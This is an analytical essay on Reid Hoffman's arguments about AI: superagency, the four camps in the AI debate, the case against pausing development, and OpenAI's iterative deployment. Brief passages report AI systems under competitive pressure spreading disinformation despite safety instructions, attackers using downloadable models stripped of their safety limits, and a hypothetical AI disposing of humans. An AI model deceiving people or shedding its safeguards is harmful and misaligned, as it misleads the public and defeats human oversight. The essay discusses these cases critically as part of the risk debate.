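# Reid Hoffman on AI: "Superagency", the case against stopping, and his views on regulation

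## Reid Hoffman, his two AI books and what he means by superagency

Reid Hoffman, born in California in 1967, is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist. He co-founded LinkedIn, the professional social network, and has backed AI organisations since 2015. He is one of the best-known advocates of building AI quickly and giving as many people as possible access to it. He made that case in *Impromptu* (2023), written with the help of an AI system, and *Superagency* (2025), written with the technology journalist Greg Beato. In both books he argues that AI will expand what people can do. In *Superagency* he adds that a society learns to handle such a technology by using it and correcting it along the way, and that holding it back is more dangerous. In 2026 he still opposed a halt, and he also wrote that AI carries a real existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent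 loss of humanity's prospects.

### His roles in the industry

Hoffman was among the first donors to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, when it launched as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015. In 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm, he led the first round of investment and joined the board, where he stayed until early 2023. Hoffman gives these dates in *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, an extract from the introduction to *Superagency*. According to GeekWire (2026), he left the board because of potential conflicts with his position as a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that was investing in AI companies, and with his role in an AI company he had co-founded.

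That company was Inflection AI, which he started in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind. It built a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and took a licence from the company, in a deal reportedly worth $650 million. Hoffman was on both sides of the deal, as a founder of Inflection and a member of Microsoft's board, which he had joined in 2017 after Microsoft bought LinkedIn for $26.2 billion.

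Hoffman is about to leave Microsoft's board. He told the company in June 2026 that he would not stand for re-election, and Microsoft reported in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, that his decision was not due to any disagreement with management. He remains a director until the annual meeting, which the shareholder group Investor Advocates for Social Justice dates to December 8, 2026 in its filing *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). He said he wanted to get back to "founder mode" in a video quoted in Bloomberg's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft's Board* (2026). He was referring to Manas AI, a drug-discovery startup that he launched in January 2025 with the cancer researcher Siddhartha Mukherjee.

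Hoffman has also invested in two direct rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX 'isn't an AI company'*. Lichtenberg pointed out that Hoffman therefore had a vested interest when he said on a podcast that there was plenty of room for both companies to win.

### *Impromptu*: a book written with GPT-4

In July 2022, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board, asked the unreleased GPT-4 how many restaurant inspectors it takes to change a lightbulb. GPT-4 is a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting what comes next. It answered that the job takes four, the last of them to write a citation for the wrong wattage. Hoffman thought this was so much better than earlier models' attempts that he decided to write a book about GPT-4 with its help.

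In *Impromptu*, Hoffman (2023) types questions to GPT-4, prints its replies under its name, notes where he has shortened them, and writes the prose in between. He does this chapter by chapter for education, justice, journalism, creative work and his own job. The book includes an invented conversation in which Galileo and Alan Turing discuss dialogue as a way of doing science. Hoffman calls the book a "travelog" because, he says, the field was moving too fast for anything more definitive. He also devotes a chapter to the model's fabrications.

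Hoffman's exchanges with GPT-4 work well as a demonstration but are a weak way to test opinions. For example, after New York City's schools banned ChatGPT, he asked GPT-4 for the benefits and drawbacks of the ban and got a balanced list. He then asked whether it was fair to say that the ban did more harm than good, and GPT-4 answered yes. A reader learns little from that agreement, because the question had suggested the answer Hoffman preferred. To his credit, he also prints replies that go against his views, such as one pointing out that smartphones and longer lives have not reached everyone equally.

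His main thesis is "Amplifying Human Abilities". He writes that GPT-4 is a more powerful tool when people treat it as a co-pilot and add their own judgement than when they let it do all the work. He presents this as a choice about how to use the system, but the thesis depends on the fact that in 2023 a person working with the model did better than the model alone. By 2025 he was asking in print what happens to human agency once AI systems can replace people entirely. In the 2026 podcast that Lichtenberg reports, he said that AI can do many amazing things by itself "but is not complete", so humans still have something important to add. This claim is narrower than his original one, and it could stop being true.

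Hoffman's case rests on an argument about human nature. He thinks *Homo sapiens*, the wise human, is the wrong name for the species and proposes *Homo techne*, the human who makes tools, instead. He argues that tool use came long before the large sapiens brain, and he counts Lucy, the fossil found in 1974, among the early tool-users. She belonged to a small-brained species that lived more than three million years ago. Hoffman concludes that tool use drove the growth of intelligence, which makes technology part of what made people human. He expects the people of 2060 to be "more human than us, not less" because of what they will have built by then.

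Even if Hoffman is right about prehistory, it does not follow that any given tool is good for the people who live with it. He partly concedes this, writing that stone, fire and the larger brain all brought new ways to kill, and that technologies are "never neutral" because their makers build values into them. An argument from human nature applies equally to good and bad tools, so telling them apart requires some other basis.

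### Agency, and the two steps to superagency

The main addition in the second book is agency. Hoffman and Beato (2025) cover it in the eleven chapters of *Superagency*, with titles such as "The Triumph of the Private Commons", "Innovation is Safety" and "Informational GPS". They sort the AI debate into four camps, argue for wide and early release, and end with what this means for the United States. Hoffman told Fortune (2025) that he built the book round agency because each fear of AI he looked at, whether of killer robots, lost jobs or lost privacy, was a fear about human agency.

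Hoffman defines agency in the introduction as "our ability to make choices and exert influence on our lives". In Fast Company's *Reid Hoffman says that AI can give you superpowers*, he adds that nobody has unlimited agency, but everyone has some and wants it. Superagency is a state of society. A November 2025 review of the book, also titled *Superagency*, quotes the definition of it as what happens when a critical mass of people empowered by AI "begin to operate at levels that compound through society".

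There are two claims in this, and they need separate evidence.

1. AI gives the individuals who use it abilities that they did not have before.
2. When enough people have those abilities, the gains build on one another and reach everyone, including people who never touch the technology.

Hoffman's standard example of superagency is the car. A car lets its owner go places. In Marketplace's *Superagency explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he adds that once other people had cars too, doctors could make home visits and moving house became much easier. A patient could benefit from the doctor's car without owning one. For AI, Hoffman gives the example of a radiologist. He would rather have his scan read by a radiologist with an AI than by one without, and he would get the better reading even if he never used AI himself.

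The example mixes two mechanisms. One is spillover, where a professional with a better tool serves a client who lacks it. The other is the network effect, where a tool becomes more useful to each owner as more people own one, as with telephones. Non-users gain through spillover, but only under certain conditions. The doctor has to use the car for house calls rather than move the practice somewhere only drivers can reach. Patients have to get some of the time saved. And other people must not use their new abilities against the non-user, a problem Hoffman raised in *Impromptu* when he noted that the tools that help a farmer find customers also help a ransomware gang.

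Hoffman leaves open whether the gains will reach everyone. Rufus Griscom, introducing *What Could Possibly Go Right?* by Hoffman and Beato, quotes him as foreseeing superpowers for "a very broad swath of human beings — and hopefully, ultimately all".

### The compass, the private commons and informational GPS

Hoffman and Beato propose a rule they call the techno-humanist compass, which is to prefer technologies, and uses of them, that broadly increase individual and collective agency. They chose a compass over a blueprint because nobody knows the terrain ahead, and a compass lets people keep a heading and correct it as they go. They also mean it as an answer to the charge of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic whatever people want. Hoffman concedes part of that charge, writing that if a technology can be created, humans will create it. But he thinks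 people can still choose how to shape it, and he wants billions of them to have equitable, hands-on access to AI so that they can do so.

The rule favours a tutor that teaches a pupil to write over a service that writes the pupil's essay, and it counts broad access as a good in itself. It is much less helpful where one person gains agency at another's expense, because "broadly" does not specify how many people may lose agency, or how much. The introduction does not name a technology that the rule would have led people to avoid. Hoffman writes there that every new technology, from language to the mobile phone, has expanded what it means to be human. If that is true without exception, the rule can only help people choose between uses of a technology and can never give them a reason not to build one.

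One example the authors give of technology that enlarges people's agency is the "private commons", their name for privately run platforms that gain value as people contribute to them. LinkedIn fits the description because each new profile makes the network more useful to the other members, which is also the second step of superagency on a small scale. The *Superagency* review presents the idea as a compromise in the dispute over personal data, with people giving up some privacy in return for a quasi-public service.

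The word "commons" ordinarily suggests a resource that its users share and have some say over. On a private platform, the owner sets the terms and may sell the whole thing, as LinkedIn's owners did. Members may gain a great deal from such a service and still have no vote in how it runs. They can leave, but leaving gets harder as the platform becomes more useful, because everyone else is still on it. The book defines agency as influence over one's life, so by its own definition this ought to count as a drawback.

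The authors compare a language model to "informational GPS". Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who summarised their essay on the subject on his blog, explains the comparison. Satellite navigation tells drivers where they are, what is nearby and how to reach their destination, and it works out a new route when they ignore a suggested turn. AI does something similar for a person facing a dense legal document, an unfamiliar scientific concept or a new project. The user chooses the goal, and AI reduces the expertise needed to reach it.

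This is probably the most helpful comparison in the book, and it explains why Hoffman thinks of AI as adding to a person's control. It works less well when the AI makes a mistake. A driver can see from the road within minutes that the navigation has failed, but a tenant who asks for a summary of a lease because the lease is unreadable has no such check. *Impromptu* reported that GPT-4 mixed its useful answers with "some fairly spectacular bullshit". Models have improved enormously since, but the problem comes as much from the user's position as from the error rate, because people most want AI's help where they are least able to judge it.

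### Do the gains compound?

In the introduction, Hoffman supports the second step with historical examples. People feared the printing press, the power loom, the telephone and the car, yet all four became mainstays of modern life. This shows that the technologies outlasted the fear of them, but the second step also requires evidence that people who did not own the machines gained because others owned them.

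Hoffman gave the best historical case for superagency two years earlier, in *Impromptu*. He writes that the average human life has doubled in length in a hundred years, thanks to antibiotics, vaccines and other scientific advances. Most of the people who gained had no hand in the science. But Hoffman takes the figure from the writer Steven Johnson, and he also repeats Johnson's point that policy choices, advocacy campaigns and regulation were equally important. As another example of progress, he cites a 78 percent fall in the combined emissions of six air pollutants in the United States since 1970, which he dates from the Clean Air Act.

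So the gains did spread, and institutions did much to spread them. The definition of superagency leaves institutions out, because in it the compounding comes from a critical mass of empowered individuals. The same gap appears in a thought experiment from the book, which the *Superagency* review retells. The Luddites, textile workers who broke machines, get their way, and England soon falls behind neighbours who enjoy the advantages of modernity, including workers' rights. But unions and parliaments had to fight over those rights, which looms alone did not produce.

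If the gain compounded, it would grow as it passed through society, but in these figures it shrinks at each stage. One plausible reason is that writing code was never the only bottleneck. People still have to review the code, decide what to build and find users with time for another program. The result does not refute Hoffman. Downloads are a crude measure of benefit, since an existing program can become faster or safer without attracting new users, and much software never leaves the company that wrote it. He might also reply that the compounding will come later, once firms have reorganised around the tools. He may well be right, but that makes the second step a forecast. The evidence so far supports large gains for the people who use AI and much smaller ones for the people they serve.

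### Those who lose agency

In the Fast Company interview, Hoffman said that technological changes in agency are "mostly additive" but "never only additive", so he does not claim that everyone gains. The car gave most people more agency, but for someone who drove a horse-drawn carriage, "that agency changes". A telephone lets its owner reach other people, but it also lets them call when the owner doesn't want to be reached.

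The word "changes" understates what happened to the carriage driver, who gained as a traveller, like everybody else, but lost his trade. Whether he came out ahead depends on his age, his savings and what other work there was, not on how many motorists gained. Hoffman's historical evidence has the same gap. He recalls the experts of 1961 who feared that automation would create a class of permanently unemployed people, and answers that US unemployment is now lower than it was then. That is a fair reply to a forecast of mass unemployment, but it doesn't show how the bakers and meatcutters he mentions fared in the meantime.

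Hoffman advises workers to start using AI before a human who uses it takes their job. "How about that human being me?" he told the interviewer. This is sensible for a single worker, but it cannot work for everyone in a trade where one person with AI now does what two did before, unless demand for the work grows enough to employ both. Hoffman accepts that what he calls the cognitive industrial revolution will bring suffering, and says he wants to handle this transition better than people handled earlier ones.

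Hoffman seemed reluctant in 2026 to accept that much of that suffering had begun. Lichtenberg cites Goldman Sachs estimates that AI was eliminating a net 16,000 or so US jobs a month in April and 11,000 in June, with young people bearing a disproportionate share of the losses. Hoffman attributed most of the slump in entry-level hiring to over-hiring during the pandemic, disappointment with remote work and the difficulty businesses had planning amid global turbulence. The estimates and his explanation can both be true, since 11,000 jobs a month is a small number in a workforce the size of America's. But his explanation doesn't help the graduates who do lose out to AI, who are in the same position as the carriage drivers in his own example.

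### The conflict of interest

Hoffman profits if AI spreads, and he bluntly raises this objection himself in the introduction to *Superagency*. He writes that some might call his optimism hype and his idealism an effort to make money, and might say that his roles as founder, investor and adviser give him an ongoing incentive to oversell the benefits and play down the dangers.

He replies that the objection reverses cause and effect. He is involved in AI because he believes it can do profound good. Through that involvement he has seen the progress first hand, which strengthened his commitment, so he kept investing. He adds that he watches for dangers and is ready to adapt because he wants the technology to succeed in ways that benefit society broadly.

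This is a persuasive answer to the charge of insincerity. He gave money to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, and nothing in his record suggests that he privately believes something else. But the charge of bias matters more, and sincere people are often biased. His account describes how a bias could grow. Belief leads to investment, which gives him a view from inside the companies, and that view leads to more belief and more investment. A few pages earlier he writes that every group is "generally adept at rationalizing self-interest in the name of the greater good", and he gives no reason why investors in AI should be an exception.

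His point that an owner has reason to worry about danger has some merit. An investor in AI loses money if a product harms its users and the public turns against it. The incentive to prevent harm is weaker for harms to people who are not customers, such as displaced workers. It is weaker still for a small chance of catastrophe, because an investor can lose no more than their stake, however large the damage to everyone else.

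Hoffman's financial interests don't make his arguments wrong. Readers can check the logic of the compass or the evidence for compounding without knowing what he owns, and he lists his interests openly, which makes it easier to allow for them. The conflict matters when he asks readers to trust his account of the progress he has seen from inside, his sense of how likely the dangers are, and his promise to change course if the evidence turns against his view.

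## Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers: the four camps and the case against stopping AI

Hoffman sorts people who argue about AI into four camps by how dangerous they think it is and what they would do about it.

| Camp | What they fear or hope | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Doomers | AI may destroy humanity | A stop, or strict limits on development |
| Gloomers | AI will cost jobs, spread disinformation and deepen bias | Official oversight |
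| Zoomers | The gains from AI will far exceed the risks | Full speed, with little constraint |
| Bloomers | AI can greatly improve human life if people handle the transition well | Fast and wide release, steering around risks on the way |

Hoffman calls himself a bloomer. In *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations talk from the week the book came out, he denied that "doomer" was name-calling, since doomers use the word themselves. Some do, though others resent it. When the host asked him to argue their case as if in a school debate, he did so fairly. He said AI systems would think so much faster than people that they would become far more capable. Then either hostile humans would direct them, or the machines would see no need to keep "semi-stupid monkeys" around. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied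 this danger for about two decades, holds the doomer view. *The Problem* (2024) says MIRI's scientists expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

Hoffman's definition of a gloomer changes. In the book, gloomers think that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, and the *Superagency* review adds that they favour official oversight. But at the Wharton business school that same week, he described gloomers as people who think AI will inevitably lead to job loss, as Knowledge at Wharton reported. These definitions describe different people, because someone who campaigns for a law against biased hiring software believes the outcome is still open, while someone who thinks job loss is inevitable has little reason to ask for a law. The second kind of gloomer is also much easier to answer, because Hoffman only has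 to show that things might go well.

Hoffman defines the doomers loosely too. In Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, he included people who fear that humans will use AI for war or wreck society through job losses, a definition that covers many gloomers.

### Hard cases and the reasonable middle

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is hard to place in any one of the four camps. His company builds some of the most capable AI in the world, and in 2026 he asked for advances in the most powerful models to slow down. He shares the doomers' worry about catastrophe but builds as fast as a zoomer would. The camps don't fit him well because they tie each belief about danger to one policy, and people combine them in other ways. An engineer can think extinction is fairly likely and keep building AI because they believe a careful builder is better than a careless one.

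The scheme also has no category for people who haven't made up their minds. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute in 2026. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he joined because he doesn't really know how worried he ought to be.

One complaint about the four camps is that they make Hoffman's view look like the reasonable middle. He told Quartz that doomers and zoomers were the "two bracketing concerns" and that bloomers stood between them. Anyone can look moderate by choosing which views count as the extremes. If the extremes were MIRI and Hoffman, Amodei's request to slow down would be the middle position.

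A related complaint is that bloomers differ from zoomers mainly in tone, and it has considerable merit on the question of pace. In September 2023 Hoffman agreed that he was an "accelerationist" and argued that larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer, according to *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’* (Prakash, 2023). When an audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations asked about companies that use AI to prey on their customers, Hoffman accepted the problem and said he wouldn't slow development because of it.

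Still, some of the difference between bloomers and zoomers is real. Hoffman calls himself a tech optimist, not a tech utopian, meaning that he expects early versions of a technology to be flawed and thinks people have to shape it. The philosopher Danaher distinguishes weak and strong forms of techno-optimism, the belief that technology plays a key role in helping good prevail over bad. Bloomers hold a weaker form than zoomers do. The two camps also differ on at least one policy question. A consistent zoomer would publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Hoffman is wary of letting anyone download them because a user could retrain the model to give advice on making anthrax.

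So bloomers and zoomers disagree much more about what to guard against than about how fast to go. In the book's introduction, Hoffman says that releasing AI and learning from its use makes it easier to change pace when new evidence justifies it. He doesn't say what evidence would make him slow down.

### The argument against bans and pauses

Hoffman and Beato make their case against stopping AI in that introduction. It has four premises and a conclusion.

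1. Past alarms about technology proved wrong. Critics said that the printing press would spread heresy and misinformation, and that the car would destroy family life. In the 1960s members of Congress held hearings on whether mainframe computers threatened free will.
2. If people can create a technology, they will.
3. Coordination is hard. A group struggles to ban or contain a technology, a country struggles more, and the world struggles most. The more powerful the technology, the harder it gets.
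4. Whoever abstains leaves the future to others, because "other actors have other futures in mind".
5. Therefore people protect themselves best by steering toward a good future, because once it exists the much worse ones become harder to reach.

Hoffman had already made much of this argument against a real proposal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, and by September it had over 33,000 signatures. Speaking at a London festival that month, Hoffman called the idea "foolish" and "anti-humanist", Prakash reported. He thought it was foolish because a letter would not make everyone stop, and anti-humanist because a pause would hold back fields such as healthcare and education, where AI could help people.

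This prediction was right. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced an AI company of his own in July 2023. But the signatories had anticipated the difficulty. They asked for a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies would not agree. Hoffman's remark about letters is a good objection to a voluntary pause, but he has to rely on the book's broader claims to argue against an enforced one.

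### Past alarms and the cost of waiting

Some past alarms were more accurate than Hoffman and Beato allow. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that nearly a century of religious war followed the printing press. The critics who expected the press to spread heresy and upset society were therefore roughly right about the trouble, but they didn't foresee how much good would come of it later.

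Even a perfect record of false alarms would be little evidence about the risk of extinction, because people can only look back on technologies they survived, however large the risks were. Hoffman and Beato also write that the future is hard to foresee "for pessimists and optimists alike". That is a fair point against anyone certain of doom, but it weakens Hoffman and Beato's own confidence in steering just as much. When neither side can predict the outcome, it matters more which mistakes people can undo. Nobody could undo extinction, whereas a country that delays an AI tutor can release it a year later.

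Hoffman usually answers by comparing AI with driving. In the Marketplace interview, he said someone who demands proof of zero risk before driving to the supermarket will never get there. Asked about Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who regards AI as a threat to humanity, he said he compares risks with the drive to the airport and doesn't worry much about those of that size. He added that a much bigger risk, one that could be existential, is a reason to put more energy into steering (Liedtke, 2025, *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*).

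The comparison helps his critics more than it helps him. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so a 20-mile drive carries roughly a one in four million chance of a death. A one percent risk of extinction would be about 40,000 times larger, and it would fall on people who never chose to take it.

His better reply is that waiting also leads to deaths. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he could already foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone, better than today's average family doctor and costing under $5 an hour to run. He said the suffering people endure until someone deploys it "is all on us".

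About 60 million people die each year. If medical AI could prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 preventable deaths. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, so a year's pause would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about one in 14,000. Gowers used similar arithmetic to explain why Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, had left mathematical research for AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save over eight million lives on average.

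Someone can accept this calculation without thinking extinction is likely, but they do have to think a pause would lower the risk. Hoffman thinks a pause could raise the risk by giving the lead to worse people. His case therefore depends far more on his claims about rivals than on the history of the telephone.

### Whether rivals can agree to stop

The claim that people will build whatever they can is roughly true if it means that someone eventually will. A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, although most of his field thought editing embryos for this purpose was wrong. But a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice did not spread. Supporters of a pause want a delay, which only requires most capable people to hold off for a while.

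Hoffman doubts that humanity makes such choices. In *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI* (Goldman, 2025), he said that he had never seen "we all decide" happen. In his view, people have a right to build a product and others have a right to adopt it, so broadly the market chooses. He made a partial exception for cigarettes and opioids, which harm the people who buy them. A product that might kill people who never bought it would seem to deserve a larger exception. He also allowed that things would be different if large numbers of people across several industries and governments said no, which would require coordination.

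Governments have sometimes managed that. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every UN member eventually joined. Nuclear weapons are a harder test. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now, though many more could build them. Under another 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

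These cases count against the idea that coordination always gets harder as a technology gets more powerful. A more powerful technology gives countries more reason to cheat, but also more reason to want an agreement. The cost of giving up the technology and the ease of checking compliance seem to matter more. Few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals, affordable substitutes soon appeared, and scientists could measure the gases in the atmosphere. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it.

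A letter has led to a research pause before. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and laboratories did so until attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the next year. But the field was small, and no company had billions of dollars at stake.

AI is easier to check than germs and much harder to give up than aerosol propellants. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and chips that few companies can make. But finished models are easy to copy, and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller machines over time. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, made a version of this objection on a New York Times panel in November 2026, after the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks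 had called for a pause in frontier training. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, Hodak said a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems right about a permanent ban on all training. It is much less convincing against a pause of a few years for the largest projects, which inspectors could check at a modest number of sites.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but haven't agreed to any limits. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US had announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for handling AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US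 Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement. The two governments clearly think they share some danger if they are setting up a channel for incidents, but they are a long way from letting inspectors into each other's data centres.

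### The argument with Aza Raskin

In late 2025, after another open letter called for a halt, Hoffman discussed it with Aza Raskin, who invented infinite scroll and now campaigns for caution with AI. Their conversation appears in the Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*.

Raskin said that companies were releasing the most powerful and least controllable technology ever invented, faster than any before it and with every incentive to cut corners on safety. Each wanted the enormous prize that would go to the winner. He wouldn't give a plain yes or no to a pause, because he thought the real task was finding a way for developers to coordinate.

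Hoffman conceded that the danger was "above zero", which he found stunning. But he called pause letters "frankly dumb" because only conscientious people heed them, leaving the design of the technology to people who don't care. He wanted critics to accept that a race was under way and name actions that would improve the odds within it.

This is a strong argument against good people stopping alone, but a weaker one against a law. Hoffman pointed out that groups inside the American technology industry are racing each other as well as China. Congress could bind all of the American groups at once.

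Raskin's best reply was that people who say "we have to beat China" imagine a race toward a weapon they can control, when nobody has shown that they can control it. If he is right, a country gains little by building it first. Hoffman's warning about leaving the future to others only works if AI will mostly do what its builders want, because otherwise their values matter little. Hoffman told Raskin that better control was worth working for but that complete control was a "chimera". That is probably true, and it should worry someone who wants to build much more capable systems quickly.

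Raskin also cited some evidence that competition changes behaviour. In the experiment *Moloch's Bargain*, AI systems competed for sales, votes or attention from simulated audiences. By his account, the systems had instructions to be safe and truthful, yet an 8 percent gain in engagement came with a 188 percent rise in disinformation. The result concerns misleading posts, not extinction, but it shows how a race can override the intentions of the people in it.

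The two men never settled how likely disaster is. Hoffman mentioned a 60 percent chance of extinction, which he attributed to Hinton, and said he could believe a figure that high only for something like a massive asteroid headed straight for Earth. His own estimate, "above zero", could mean almost any probability. A reviewer for Asia Times who liked *Superagency* had complained earlier that the book never says how serious the "Terminator" risk is.

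Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He answers the asteroid comparison well, though he wasn't responding to Hoffman. Astronomers can calculate an orbit, but Irving's figure reflects how many basic questions about AI remain open, and he doesn't claim it is precise. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) argues that people can't expect to settle these disputes before it is too late to change course, so they should pause development now. Irving and Hoffman agree that the uncertainty won't go away soon. Hoffman concludes that people should learn as they go, but Irving thinks they should stop before they make a mistake they couldn't learn from.

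Raskin made the same point with school grades. He gave humanity a C minus for its handling of the Industrial Revolution, which brought child labour, lead poisoning and rainwater too polluted to drink. People muddled through that, but he thought a C minus with AI would turn into an F. Hoffman agreed that humanity needed a much better grade and said AI could help it get one.

That reply depends on steering working. The difficulty of stopping doesn't show that steering will work, because steering needs cooperation too. A company that spends months making a model safer can lose customers to one that doesn't, just as a company that pauses can. Hoffman could answer that not every company has to steer, since one company can win customers by building a better product. This works for faults that customers notice, but it does little about a small chance of catastrophe, which customers cannot see in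 the product. Hoffman and Beato write that prohibition or constraint "alone is never enough", and few supporters of a pause would disagree, since they want time to make the steering better.

### From "speed bumps" to "genuine existential risk"

In December 2023 Hoffman regarded AI's risks as speed bumps and said the important thing was "to not fumble the future", according to Fortune (2023). But by September 2026, in *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) wrote that there "is genuine existential risk", that it is "genuinely complicated", and that many experts are wrestling with it in good faith. He mentions researchers who resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic because they feared their employers were failing to manage the risk of extinction. He says companies that issue such warnings cannot then ask the public to welcome AI on faith.

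Hoffman now describes two extreme camps. Extreme accelerationists believe that "speed is safety" and that whoever builds the most capable systems will set the rules. He objects that they rarely offer to pay for the disruption themselves and have little to give a worker who loses a job in 2027. Some of this criticism applies to his own earlier position. He wrote a chapter called "Innovation is Safety" and accepted the label "accelerationist" in 2023, which put him fairly close to the view he now calls extreme. He has also adopted much of the gloomers' argument about jobs and household bills.

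Hoffman says extreme decelerationists want to stop all development until people understand what they are building. He replies that this depends on global cooperation found only in "a more utopian world", and that a moratorium by the well-intentioned would shift power to "less accountable hands". He made the same argument against the pause letters. But the argument is aimed at an "absolute moratorium", and the 2023 letter asked for a far narrower pause that would not have applied to existing systems or smaller models.

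His concessions go beyond tone. In the same essay he applauds Amodei's call to slow the most powerful models, and says that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's agreement on pacing "shows that collaboration is possible". In 2023 he had called a six-month pause at the frontier foolish. Amodei's proposal includes more supporting measures, such as outside evaluators and government safety requirements, but like the pause, it involves rivals agreeing to go slower than they could. If rivals can agree to that, coordination is not as hopeless as *Superagency* made it sound.

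It isn't clear how firmly he holds to this. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year* that on December 7, 2026, he still didn't want anyone to slow down. Hoffman said that people hope to predict the future perfectly by slowing down, and that "you can't". But slowing down can also give them time to test a model and fix its faults before a stronger one arrives, which doesn't require predicting the future. Perhaps he was rejecting a general slowdown and would accept a negotiated one for a few of the strongest models, but he didn't make that distinction in the remarks Lichtenberg quotes.

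That day Hoffman also predicted a "cyber hurricane" for 2027 and said the chance that people would need to rewrite the internet was "above 0%". He said the October attacks that heated supermarket refrigerators across France were an early sign. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denied it. Hoffman said he had no inside information but thought the attackers had probably used downloadable AI models stripped of their safety limits. He proposed putting more computing power and work into defence.

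If he is right about how the attackers worked, the case supports both sides. Attackers like these would ignore any pause, so defenders need good AI. But the attackers would also have been using a model that someone else built and released, and a pause by the leading developers would eventually have limited the models they could download.

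## Iterative deployment: the claim that wide release makes AI safer

Hoffman's alternative to stopping AI is to release it early and fix what goes wrong. He calls this iterative deployment, a term he credits to OpenAI, which developed much of the method while he sat on its board.

### OpenAI's method

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. Fearing misuse, OpenAI released only a partial version at first and the full model months later. Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought these fears were overblown.

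OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and from June 2020 let outside developers send it text and get answers back. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the routine:

1. Staff test the model for risks before anyone outside uses it.
2. They open it to a small group and cap how much each user can do with it.
3. They watch for faults and misuse, and try out riskier uses with a few customers.
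4. They correct the model and the rules, then let more people in.

OpenAI's staff learned things from this routine that they had not guessed. They had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but many of the hundreds of people they stopped from misusing GPT-3 were doing other things, such as writing spam for dubious medical products. Staff had also capped the length of the model's answers because they expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot then showed that the cap made little difference to rule-breaking, and they came to think that short posts might be the bigger danger. They probably could not have learned this without real users, but those users were developers whom OpenAI had let in gradually from a waiting list, which is well short of wide release.

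OpenAI released ChatGPT widely in November 2022, free to anyone who signed up. In its launch announcement, under the heading "Iterative deployment", OpenAI (2022) asked users to report bad answers and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for feedback. Within about two months, an estimated 100 million people were using ChatGPT. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI had decided that the best way to reach a safe future was to let many people get used to the technology and expose its flaws quickly.

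That decision combined two kinds of learning. Developers learn where their system fails, and the public learns what AI can do and how to live with it. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that a company can learn only so much in a lab and that society needs time to adjust. The public's learning requires wide release because people can only learn from a system they can use, but developers can often learn a great deal from a few hundred users.

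### How big each step can be

Iterative deployment assumes that tomorrow's systems will resemble today's. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which drew wide comment in March 2025, states this assumption explicitly. If AI improves gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, but if it improves in a sudden leap, experience with a harmless system could be a poor guide to a dangerous one. OpenAI said it had been so careful with GPT-2 because it expected a leap at the time, and that it now expected gradual progress.

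Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that the method works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

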